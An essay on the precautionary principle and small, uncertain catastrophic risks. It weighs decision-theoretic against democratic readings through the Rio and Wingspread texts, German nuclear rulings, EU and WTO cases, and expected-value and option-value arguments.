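# The precautionary principle and small, uncertain risks of catastrophe: decision theory or democratic demand?

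## What the precautionary principle says and two ways to read it

The precautionary principle is a family of principles about threats of serious harm that science has not yet confirmed. In the mildest versions, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection. In stronger versions, a grave enough threat is a reason to act even if it is uncertain. Daniel Steel writes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle has spread since the 1980s through international agreements on environmental issues including chlorofluorocarbons, biodiversity and the climate. Christian Munthe (2020) notes in *Precautionary Principle* that ethicists have since applied it to biotechnology, medical genetics, terrorism and artificial intelligence.

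Much of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Decision-makers disregarded the chance of lung disease until researchers had proved the causal link, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Catastrophes are a harder case because their probability may be tiny or unknown, while the burdens of precaution are often clear and immediate. An analyst facing such a threat wants to know which option is best, but people exposed to it may want to know who gave permission.

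### Rio and Wingspread

Two wordings of the precautionary principle dominate the debate. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one reason for delay but does little more. A government could still claim to be following Principle 15 if it held back because the measures were not cost-effective or because the threatened damage was minor.

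The other wording came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants wanted precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causal links are "not fully established scientifically". They placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. They also wanted the process to be "open, informed and democratic", to include the people who might be harmed, and to examine every alternative, including taking no action.

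So the Wingspread participants called for action, while the governments at Rio had only ruled out a reason for inaction. The participants also tied precaution to democracy. The Rio Declaration deals with citizens separately, in Principle 10, which covers access to information and the opportunity to take part in environmental decisions generally. The governments endorsed both precaution and participation without making either a condition of the other.

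Readers can easily make the Wingspread statement more extreme than it is. Lilian Bermejo-Luque and Javier Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, class it among the strong formulations, on which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures whatever they cost. The statement sets no ceiling on cost, but its duty to examine alternatives would make little sense if cost and likelihood never mattered. Readers can exaggerate the burden of proof in a similar way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents must show safety up to some threshold, which falls well short of absolute certainty. Where the burden lies also affects how much anyone learns about a product, because a company that must demonstrate safety has a reason to study it, while a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to.

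### The three parts of a precautionary rule

Philosophers usually break a version of the principle into three parts. The *harm condition* sets how bad a threat must be. The *knowledge condition* sets how strong the evidence for it must be. The *remedy* is what should happen once a threat meets both conditions, anything from further study to a ban. Steel illustrates the scheme with two rules. Under the first, if an activity might possibly lead to irreversible harm, regulators should ban it. Under the second, if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, they should replace it with an alternative where feasible. The harm condition is the same in both rules, but the knowledge condition is weaker in the first, because someone can satisfy "might possibly" by imagining a way the harm could happen, without finding any evidence for it.

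The two famous texts, Rio and Wingspread, leave much of this scheme unspecified. Rio's harm condition is serious or irreversible damage, while Wingspread's is harm of any kind. Both knowledge conditions state what evidence is unnecessary (full certainty at Rio, complete causal knowledge at Wingspread), but neither sets a minimum. Rio requires the remedy to be cost-effective, whereas Wingspread asks only for "precautionary measures".

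The terms of the precautionary principle are harder to specify than they look. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls climate change "catastrophic" because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he does not apply the word to a carbon tax that might cost 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050. Most readers would probably agree with him on both, but the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that agreement on two easy examples does not amount to a standard, and that nobody has explained how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.

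Part of the Wingspread statement also does not fit the scheme. Jeff Howard, in *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, counts three explicit tenets in the statement: take measures, put the burden of proof on the proponent, and keep the process open and democratic. Only the first has the form "given this harm and this evidence, do this". The other two concern who must prove what, and to whom, which is partly why people disagree about what kind of principle the precautionary principle is.

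### Why "small" and "uncertain" differ

The standard tool for choosing when outcomes are in doubt is expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (Many writers speak of expected *utility*, where the values measure how much each outcome matters to the chooser.) Suppose a new technology would certainly save 100 lives but carries a probability *p* of an accident that kills a million people. Counting only lives, the expected value of going ahead is

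100 − (1,000,000 × *p*).

If *p* is one in a million, the accident subtracts one life from the sum, leaving a net gain of 99 lives. That one life is an average over many such gambles. In any single gamble, the accident kills either nobody or a million people.

Now suppose the engineers can say only that *p* lies somewhere between zero and one per cent. The same formula gives anything from 100 lives gained to 9,900 lost. An analyst could take the midpoint, half a per cent, and report an expected loss of 4,900, but the evidence gives no reason to choose the midpoint over any other value in the range.

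"Small" describes the size of a probability, and "uncertain" describes how well anyone knows it. An estimate of one in a million from a well-tested model is small and fairly firm. If the estimate is "somewhere between zero and one per cent", the true probability could be lower than one in a million or up to ten thousand times higher. Another year of data would probably change the first estimate very little, but it could reverse a decision based on the second.

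Decision theorists have names for these situations. Under *risk*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities, or only imprecise ones; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.4. Under *ignorance*, the chooser does not know all the possible outcomes. Some authors instead reserve "ignorance" for cases in which the outcomes are clear but there is no information about their probabilities.

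*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, strictly, almost the only clear cases of risk are textbook dice and coins, so nearly every real decision involves some uncertainty. *The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction* (2017) goes further and argues that the distinction makes no practical difference, because it depends entirely on what it means to "have" a probability. This is at least partly right, since if a probability is just a person's degree of confidence, anyone can produce one for anything. That ease worries Andy Stirling (2016), who thinks risk assessors hide uncertainty and ignorance when they put a single aggregated number on a poorly understood hazard. The two points are compatible. A forced guess may be good enough to act on, but a minister who hears only "half a per cent" doesn't learn that the true figure might be almost nothing, or that waiting a year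 might reveal it.

### Two readings

On the *decision-theoretic reading*, the precautionary principle is a rule for choosing between options, given their possible outcomes and what is known of their likelihoods, or else it is a poor substitute for such a rule. Friends and critics of precaution both hold this view. Some friends identify the principle with maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Among the critics, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein insisted in 2005, on Munthe's account, that the only alternative to flawed versions of the principle is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, in essence the maximising of expected utility. (He has since allowed the principle some role.)

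This reading is attractive because it considers the harm that caution can do. Banning a pesticide may protect a river but let malaria spread, and critics argue that a principle that ignores such effects leads to paralysis. Comparing both dangers on the same scale also makes it harder for a vivid threat to draw attention away from a dull one, and the comparison can include people who have no say in the decision, such as future generations.

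On the *democratic reading*, the principle states what citizens may demand, or who may decide, when some people expose others to grave and uncertain risks. In *Risk and Fear* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk adapts the ethical rules for research on human subjects to dangerous technologies. She concludes that restricting research because the public is afraid can be permissible before there is sufficient evidence of harm. In an interview for Undark, *Risky Science and Public Consent* (2024), she answered "Yes absolutely" when asked whether the people should be able to decide if risky science takes place.

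This reading appeals to people because large technological risks rarely fall only on those who chose them. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that risks to society, such as those from liquefied natural gas plants, tend to be involuntary, while people have more choice about individual risks such as eating a fatty diet. She therefore lists the conditions for imposing a risk on society as a separate ethical question from who should evaluate it and by which rules.

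Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss a case from the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur that separates the two readings. A man may play Russian roulette on himself if he thinks the prize is worth the danger. Suppose he instead points the gun at a stranger who has not agreed to play. The odds and the prize are the same, and one person may die, so a calculation that gives every life equal weight returns the same answer for both games. Petrenko and McArthur hold that the game with the stranger is unacceptable whatever anyone stands to gain, even if the chance of death is one in many millions. Expected value addresses whether the gamble is worth taking, but not whether the man is entitled to impose it on someone else.

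Neither reading works entirely without the other. Motor traffic puts thousands of people at risk without their consent, and a strict consent rule would stop it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar conclude that precaution is a political principle rather than a moral absolute. A community has to reconcile the duty not to impose unconsented risks with its other goals, which requires some weighing of benefits and drawbacks. Their version also doesn't always favour caution, since a country facing famine may reasonably accept farming methods that a rich country would refuse. A decision theorist, in turn, can include public dread or unfairness in the calculation as harms. That probably wouldn't satisfy the stranger, who would still complain that nobody asked him. In practice, the two readings give different answers when a careful calculation favours going ahead but the people exposed refuse, or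 when the public wants something that the calculation weighs against.

Some writers treat precaution as a rule about evidence instead. On this *epistemic* interpretation, regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Toxicologists do something like this when they divide a dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans. Such rules supply the inputs to a decision, so they belong mostly with the decision-theoretic reading. But choosing 100 over 10 is also a decision about how much to protect people, which gives citizens a claim to a say in it. Munthe likewise treats deciding how much to find out before acting as a special case of balancing risks against benefits, because delay can also be morally bad.

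*Procedural* interpretations are split between the two readings. Duties to consult the public and to carry the burden of proof best fit the democratic reading. Steel's meta-precautionary principle, that decision-makers should avoid rules which scientific uncertainty can paralyse, is also procedural, but it fits the decision-theoretic reading because it is a test for decision rules. Steel wants a single principle to guide choices, set standards of evidence and constrain procedure. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the same harm could then be counted two or three times. With genetically modified crops, for example, scientists would lean towards finding danger, governments would tell regulators to favour precaution, and the regulators would apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' report. The objection is fair wherever each stage adds a safety margin without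 allowing for those already added.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Arguments about precaution rely on theorems, legal texts, studies of people and case histories, and people often draw conclusions that these sources cannot support. A theorem can prove that no rule for making choices meets several attractive requirements at once, but it cannot establish which requirement to drop. Treaties, statutes and court rulings show what governments enacted and how judges applied it. Principle 15, for example, shows that governments agreed on a wording, but it is not evidence that following the principle makes anyone safer.

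Surveys and experiments can show what people want and how much their answers change with the wording of the question. This matters a good deal on the democratic reading, though defenders of that reading still need to argue that anyone is obliged to follow those wishes. Evidence about the consequences of precaution has to come from case histories. Steel bases part of his case on them. He finds many episodes in which a lack of precaution led to severe harm, and relatively few in which excessive precaution held back a useful technology. This count is useful evidence about chemicals and pollutants, where there are many episodes. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes that would happen only once, because there is no series of past cases to count and a disaster that precaution prevented looks just like a false alarm afterwards.

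## Treaties, courts and regulators: what the legal texts support

German environmental law included precaution well before the Rio Declaration. The English phrase "precautionary principle" translates *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a term that German lawmakers used in the 1970s when they restricted air pollutants suspected of killing forests. *Vorsorge* means foresight, or making provision for the future. It went beyond the older duty of the police and other authorities to avert danger. Even under that duty, as Marburger (1981) explained, German lawyers decide whether something is a "danger" by considering both the probability of harm and its possible extent, so a remote possibility of severe harm can be enough in exceptional cases. This is roughly expected-value reasoning without numbers.

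### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 the German authorities granted a first construction permit for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. It was a fast breeder, which makes plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the operator took every precaution necessary given existing scientific knowledge and technology. A local court dismissed the claim, but the state's higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for something as dangerous as a plutonium reactor. According to a summary of its ruling, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the court believed the Act breached parliamentary democracy and the separation of powers by allowing fast breeders on such terms. It referred the question to Germany's Federal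 Constitutional Court.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It held that only the legislature may decide to permit nuclear energy, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. Parliament didn't have to declare in the Act that it accepted the risks of a breeder reactor, because it bore political responsibility for the consequences anyway. The court refused to predict whether the technology would be useful or harmful, or to replace the politicians' judgment with its own, because "legal criteria for such decisions do not exist".

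The judges treated the amount of risk as a separate matter and left it largely to the executive. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once an operator has taken every precaution that current knowledge requires. The licensing authority decides how much of it to accept, since it can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can. The judges read the Act as requiring the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still the worse the accident would be. They did not say how much lower. To keep expected deaths equal, for example, an accident that would kill ten thousand people could be only a thousandth as likely as one that would kill ten, but the judges gave no such formula.

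The judges also declined to demand absolute safety. If the legislature had to exclude every threat to basic rights with certainty, they reasoned, the state could hardly permit any technology. Estimates based on "practical reason" must therefore suffice, and all citizens must bear the inescapable uncertainties that remain as *sozialadäquate Lasten*, roughly "socially appropriate burdens". The passage is well known in Germany, and the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia quotes it in a campaign flyer, *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018).

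The farmer therefore had no veto, and the Kalkar decision gives little support to the view that precaution requires the consent of each exposed person. The judges gave the basic decision to citizens collectively, through parliament, and required individual citizens to accept the remaining risk. In return, the state took on continuing duties. All its organs must try to recognise dangers in time, and the constitution may oblige the legislature to reconsider its original decision if new developments undermine the basis for it. It also mattered that the Kalkar reactor was a prototype. Parliament would not have to decide about industrial-scale breeders until the 1990s at the earliest, so the permit left that larger choice open.

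The SNR 300 reactor never went into operation. In 1982 a parliamentary commission of inquiry split over whether to start it, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) contains a majority and a minority recommendation. Construction finished in 1985. Winter's *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013) reports that every court challenge to the reactor's permits failed, but that the state government had turned against plutonium technology and refused the operating licence. The project ended in March 1991, for political reasons according to Willy Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (1992).

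Winter, who had acted as counsel in nuclear cases, found the same pattern elsewhere. Higher courts usually corrected lower courts that ruled against nuclear plants. One administrative court wanted a concrete mantle around the pressure vessel of a planned reactor at Wyhl, but the judges above it thought this excessive. Wyhl was never finished either, because the state government refused further permits while the protests continued.

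### Leaving nuclear power without new evidence

The constitutional court kept to the Kalkar framework in 2010, when it considered a complaint about experiments at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, quotes the judges as saying that a disaster "of apocalyptic magnitude" must be "completely ruled out" by the standards of current scientific and technological knowledge. The reference to current knowledge leaves room for a theoretical remainder of risk, although the wording sounds like a demand for zero risk, which nobody can prove. Kersten calls the standard ambivalent and argues that it shows that assessing such risks has become a question of political responsibility as well as science.

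Germany's parliament agreed in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 it extended the life of the plants by an average of twelve years. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, it voted 513 to 79 to cancel the extension and set a closing date for every reactor, the last of them at the end of 2022. The government relied on an ethics commission, which observed that Fukushima had not changed the risks of nuclear energy but had changed how people perceived them.

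That observation slightly understates the case. The commission also pointed out that the accident had happened in a technologically advanced country, that weeks later nobody could say how far the damage would spread, and that the reactors had not been designed for the events that destroyed them. Anyone who had thought such a failure almost impossible in a rich country had some reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But the energy companies sued, and they could reply that no one had discovered a new fault in a German reactor.

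The companies lost on the main point. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) held that the legislature could use the accident as an occasion to speed up the phase-out "even without any new findings as to dangers". The lawyers Wilhelm and Grittmann (2016) understand the court to mean that the evaluation of a high-risk technology may depend on political assessment and on whether the public accepts the risk. But the court also required the legislature to make up for electricity allowances dating from 2002 that two of the companies could no longer use up, and for investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension.

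This is the clearest legal support for the democratic reading, because the judges did not require parliament to show that the danger had grown. They also did not say that parliament had chosen well. Raetzke concluded in *Laufzeitverlängerung für Kernkraftwerke* (2022), a legal opinion for the Bavarian environment ministry, that parliament could also extend the life of two reactors without violating the constitution. Winter notes that in 2011 several state elections were imminent and the governing parties feared heavy losses. Defenders of the democratic reading may see nothing wrong with politicians listening to voters, but a decision theorist would worry that a vivid accident had drawn attention away from a slower danger. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* raises this worry, suggesting that the precautionary choice might be to keep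 nuclear power, given what scientists now know about the climate.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Union's treaties name the precautionary principle in connection with the environment but don't define it. The *Communication on the Precautionary Principle*, published in February 2000, sets out how the European Commission, the Union's executive, intended to use the principle. The Communication is a set of guidelines rather than a law, but the Union's courts check whether its institutions have followed their own published guidelines.

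The Commission distinguished between assessing a risk and managing it. As the OECD quotes it, precaution is "part of risk management, where scientific uncertainty precludes a full assessment of the risk". Officials must first identify a possible harmful effect and have scientists evaluate the evidence as fully as they can. The principle becomes relevant if that evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but is too incomplete or inconclusive to establish how large the risk is. The Commission left it to politicians to decide whether to act, and allowed them to do nothing. It described judging what level of risk is acceptable to society as an eminently political responsibility.

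The Commission set several conditions for authorities that do act. They should treat similar cases alike, keep the measure consistent with earlier ones, review it as the science develops, and be able to say who must produce the missing evidence. Two other conditions concern costs. The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, so a total ban will sometimes be excessive. They must also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, with an economic analysis where one is feasible.

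These conditions only partly resemble ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Proportionality depends on a level of protection that politicians have already chosen, so if they decide that almost no risk of a certain kind is acceptable, a very strict measure can be proportionate. Examining costs and benefits limits this somewhat, since officials who see high costs may reconsider how much protection they want. But the Commission allowed them to consider how acceptable the options are to the public, and it put the protection of health above economic considerations. It also didn't supply a rate of exchange between health and money, which an analyst would need to calculate an expected value.

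Some thought the guidelines were not clear enough. Vlek reports in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks* that a committee of the British House of Commons found the principle ill-defined and advised the government to stop using the term. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, chose not to adopt the precautionary principle explicitly in its principles for risk analysis.

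### The Pfizer case

The EU's judges gave their fullest account of the principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed in small doses to promote growth. Public-health officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines ineffective. Denmark banned the additive in 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and did not think it showed an immediate risk to public health. That December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

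The Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the abstract published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it also upheld the ban on another of the additives. The judges held that authorities need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. But authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support, and they may not insist on zero risk.

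The lower limit applies to the evidence, not the probability. Suppose a well-tested model gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, while a critic with no data asserts that the chance is one in ten. Under *Pfizer*, the authorities could act on the first figure if they thought the harm serious enough, but not on the second. This makes sense for antibiotics, where scientists can test for resistance and trace how it spreads. The limit is harder to apply to an unprecedented catastrophe, because the argument for taking it seriously may be mostly theoretical, and the judges did not explain when a theoretical argument is good enough to count as more than conjecture.

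In *Pfizer*, the court also ruled on the authority of experts. The company complained that the Council had gone against the scientific committee. The judges answered that the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities, and that scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for exercising public power. The institutions could therefore depart from the committee's opinion, but they had to give reasons of at least the same scientific standing, so citing public worry would not have been enough.

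The judges used "democratic" in a fairly modest sense, to describe institutions that answer to elected politicians. The people who ate the meat had not been consulted. The court also treated cost-benefit analysis as an expression of proportionality, and it found the ban proportionate partly because farmers could raise animals without these antibiotics, even if the alternatives cost more. The judges did not repeat the balancing themselves. In scientifically complex matters, they intervene only if the authorities have made a manifest error, so a ban they uphold may not have been the best policy.

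### Hormones in beef

In the *EC-Hormones* trade dispute, public demand conflicted with a duty to produce evidence. The European Community had banned the sale of meat, including imported meat, from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have agreed to base food-safety measures on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in such disputes, ruled in January 1998.

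The Appellate Body confirmed that each government may choose its own level of protection, including one stricter than international standards. The assessment behind a measure doesn't have to quantify the risk, and a government may rely on a minority view among scientists if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The Appellate Body added that responsible governments commonly act with prudence when people's lives are at stake. But it held that the precautionary principle does not override the duty to assess the risk, and declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law.

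The Europeans lost because they had too little evidence about residues in meat from treated cattle, though they had general evidence that the hormones could cause cancer. One expert had estimated that such meat might cause a small number of breast cancers. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because it did not come from studies of those residues, not because the number was small. The treaty allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, provided that the government seeks more information, but the Europeans had not relied on that exception.

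European consumers strongly opposed hormones in beef, and their opposition helped persuade the Appellate Body that the ban was not simply disguised protection for European farmers. But it couldn't take the place of a risk assessment. The German parliament could close the country's reactors after public feeling changed, without new findings, whereas a WTO member that wanted to keep out foreign beef needed evidence about the beef. The requirements differed because the German judges were deciding what a legislature may do to companies under its own constitution, while the Appellate Body was enforcing a promise between governments, made largely to stop them from using health as an excuse to block trade.

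### What the texts support

Across these cases, lawyers have settled on a rough division of labour. Experts estimate the risk, political bodies decide how much of it to accept, and the principle of proportionality requires those bodies to consider the burdens their choice will impose. Each reading fits part of this arrangement. The sliding scale in Kalkar and the examination of costs and benefits in Brussels are close to decision theory. The power of political bodies to set an acceptable level of risk, even one that differs from expert advice, fits the democratic reading.

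The division between assessing a risk and deciding how much of it to accept is less clear in practice. In *Kalkar*, the same licensing authority did both for a reactor. In *Pfizer*, politicians who wanted to depart from the scientists' advice had to give scientific reasons of their own. Deciding whether there are reasonable grounds for concern also involves judging both the evidence and how cautious to be.

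Officials can follow the instructions in the legal texts while disagreeing about what justifies them, so the law has not shown either reading to be correct. Judges often defer to a parliament because they think courts are badly placed to decide, which is compatible with thinking that the parliament should have maximised expected value and failed to. A decision theorist can also accept political control of risk for practical reasons, for instance because politicians who can lose office have an incentive to be careful, without believing that citizens have any special claim against those who endanger them. Likewise, a defender of the democratic reading can accept cost-benefit analysis as useful information for the people who decide.

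Some of the wording is also open enough for authors to extend it, either to give citizens a larger part in the decision or to give analysts more to calculate. Vlek gives an example of each, both presented as versions of the precautionary principle. A UNESCO commission on ethics wrote in 2005 that the choice of precautionary action should result from a participatory process. John Graham, an American risk analyst, proposed in 2001 to extend the Rio wording so that decision-makers would first consider the risks created by the precautions themselves and the promise of further research.

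The wording is also a poor guide to what governments will do. The OECD's review of comparative studies found that governments apply the principle with a high degree of discretion, often in heavily politicised decisions, and that a consistent pattern is hard to detect even within a single country. An official who has followed every step in the Commission's guidelines still has to judge whether reducing a particular chance of catastrophe is worth a particular cost.

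## What expected-value reasoning already requires

Critics who would replace the precautionary principle with expected-value reasoning can sound less cautious than they are. If a catastrophe is bad enough, an analyst who maximises expected value will give up an almost certain benefit to avoid a small risk of it.

Suppose that going ahead with a project is worth +10 if all goes well and −10,000 if catastrophe follows, while holding back is worth 0. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is

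10 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 10 − 10,010 × *p*.

The two options are equally good when this comes to zero, which happens when

*p* = 10 / 10,010 ≈ 0.000999,

or about one in a thousand. This is the *break-even probability*. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, the project will succeed 199 times out of 200, but its expected value is about −40 and the analyst should refuse it. Nobody has to prove first that the project is dangerous. To that extent expected-value reasoning agrees with Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

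The break-even probability would fall to about one in 100,000 if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse, and rise to about one in a hundred if the benefit were ten times larger. A country that badly needs the project can therefore reasonably accept more risk than one that doesn't.

### When nobody knows the probability

Now suppose that *p* lies between zero and 1 per cent, and that the analyst has some reason to think every value in the range equally likely. The average is 0.5 per cent, so the expected value is again about −40. Imagine drawing a ticket from a hat full of tickets numbered evenly from zero to 1 per cent, then running the project with that probability of catastrophe. If this were repeated many times, catastrophe would follow 0.5 per cent of the time, just as it would if every ticket were marked 0.5 per cent.

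Under expected-value reasoning, uncertainty about a probability is not in itself a reason for more caution. Anyone who would accept a known chance of disaster but refuse an uncertain chance with the same average probability must be using a different rule, and some decision theorists defend such rules.

Uncertainty often does change the average, however. Suppose that the engineers' best estimate is one in ten thousand, about a tenth of the break-even probability. They also see a one-in-ten chance that they have misunderstood the system, in which case the probability is 1 per cent. The average is

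0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

which is slightly above break-even. They should hold back, even though they are 90 per cent confident that the project is safe enough. Over nine-tenths of the danger comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

### How bad the disaster would be

The philosopher John Broome thinks most people accept expected-value reasoning once someone explains it. His *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013) gives the example of a fire extinguisher, which can be worth buying even though your house probably won't catch fire. He complains that climate scientists concentrate on the most likely outcomes, but he sympathises, because the centre of a distribution is easier to estimate from data than its edges.

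His main evidence concerns *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow if greenhouse gas concentrations doubled and stayed there. In the studies he discusses, the most likely value tends to be between one and three degrees Celsius, but in more than half of them the estimated chance of a value above 6.7 degrees is over 5 per cent. (Climate scientists have since narrowed the range.) Warming of six or ten degrees could make it impossible for the Earth to support billions of people.

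It doesn't follow that this possibility should dominate climate policy. Broome cites World Health Organization reports which imply that the climate change we should expect anyway will kill tens of millions of people. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe that would kill billions also has an expected death toll in the tens of millions. If we count only deaths, the unlikely catastrophe and the likely damage matter about equally.

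The result changes if the count includes people who would never be born. Broome estimates, conservatively, that extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of lives. If their absence is bad, it could outweigh everything else. But most people think adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, which Broome calls the *intuition of neutrality*. Those who hold it must either find another explanation of why extinction would be so terrible or accept that it would be less bad than they thought.

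The −10,000 in the example is therefore a moral judgement, and scientists can't measure it. Broome makes the same point about the United Nations climate convention, which commits governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Scientists can estimate the effects of a given concentration of greenhouse gas, but whether that concentration is dangerous depends on how bad those effects are and what it would cost to prevent them. A defender of the democratic reading could reasonably ask who should make that judgement on everyone's behalf.

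### Keeping the choice open

So far the analyst has made one choice and learned nothing in time to change it. Uncertainty matters more if research can reduce it before an irreversible step.

Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is either zero or 0.15 per cent, and that the two are equally likely. The average, 0.075 per cent, is below break-even, so an analyst who had to decide today should go ahead. But a year of research would reveal which figure is correct. Waiting costs 2 of the 10 units of benefit, and catastrophe cannot happen during the first year. The analyst's options then look like this:

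| Option | Value if *p* is zero | Value if *p* is 0.15% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now, with no way back | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Go ahead now, but withdraw if the news is bad | 10 | 2 | 6 |

If going ahead is irreversible, it is better to wait, because the analyst can then use what the research reveals. Without any results, waiting would be worth only about 0.5. Waiting would also stop being the best option if the loss from delay exceeded about 5 units. If the analyst could withdraw later, there would be no reason to wait, since the project could earn its first year's benefit while the research continued.

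Economists call the extra worth of keeping a choice open *option value*, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that when an activity may do irreversible damage to the environment, an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Neither result depends on a special dislike of risk, so a society that simply maximises expected value should favour the flexible option more if it expects to learn something than if it expects to learn nothing.

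Cass Sunstein, who had attacked stronger versions of the precautionary principle, used this idea to build a version for irreversible harm. He argued that it can be worth paying a premium to avoid irreversible damage while knowledge improves. The principle is attractive partly because it explains when precaution should end, but it is harder to apply than it looks because precautions can be irreversible too. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the pollution is fairly harmless cannot immediately get its money back. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which is sometimes the risky one.

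The argument also applies only if someone is likely to learn more about a threat before it arrives. Otherwise, waiting has no option value, however uncertain the threat is.

### How learning can justify less caution

The prospect of learning can even be a reason to take fewer precautions now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a society that uses a substance which may turn out to be toxic. The society uses an amount *c₁* in the first period and *c₂* in the second. A fraction *δ* of the first amount remains in the environment, and each unit present in the second period does damage *x*, which nobody yet knows. What people have left in the second period is

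*c₂* − *x* × (*δc₁* + *c₂*).

The three economists compare two societies with the same beliefs about *x* today. Only one expects research results before the second period. If the precautionary principle correctly requires early action while science progresses, that society should use no more of the substance in the first period than the other.

Better research has two opposing effects on how much of the substance a society uses now. The society with better research can later use the substance freely if it is harmless and sparingly if it isn't. Its future is therefore better on average, which gives it less reason to make sacrifices now. But its future is also more variable, because how much it uses later will depend on what the researchers find. A society that worries about a variable future will prepare by using less now, so that less of the substance remains.

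Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function *v*, which describes how much people value different amounts of consumption in the second period. Economists measure *risk aversion* by *A* = −*v″*/*v′* and *prudence* by *P* = −*v‴*/*v″*. Risk aversion is, roughly, a dislike of gambles, while prudence is a tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and his co-authors found that better information justifies more precaution today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

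*P* ≥ 2*A*.

This condition is demanding. In a common family of utility functions with coefficient of relative risk aversion *γ*, risk aversion at consumption *c* is *γ*/*c* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*c*. Prudence is therefore more than twice risk aversion only if *γ* is less than 1. Published estimates of *γ* run from 0.1 to 100, and explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds would take a value of about 30. If *γ* is above 1, people who expect to learn more should use more of the suspect substance now, at least when they can reverse the build-up later.

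Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with simulations in which *x* has two possible values that are equally likely at first. When *γ* is 0.5, research that would shift those odds to 70:30 cuts the best first-period use from 10 to 4. If society also cannot remove the substance faster than it decays naturally, the best level falls below 2. When *γ* is 2, the same research raises the best first-period use if the build-up is reversible, and has mixed effects if it isn't. When *γ* is 1, learning makes no difference unless the build-up is irreversible. Many climate models have assumed a value of 1, which may be why their builders found that future learning hardly affects how much to cut emissions today.

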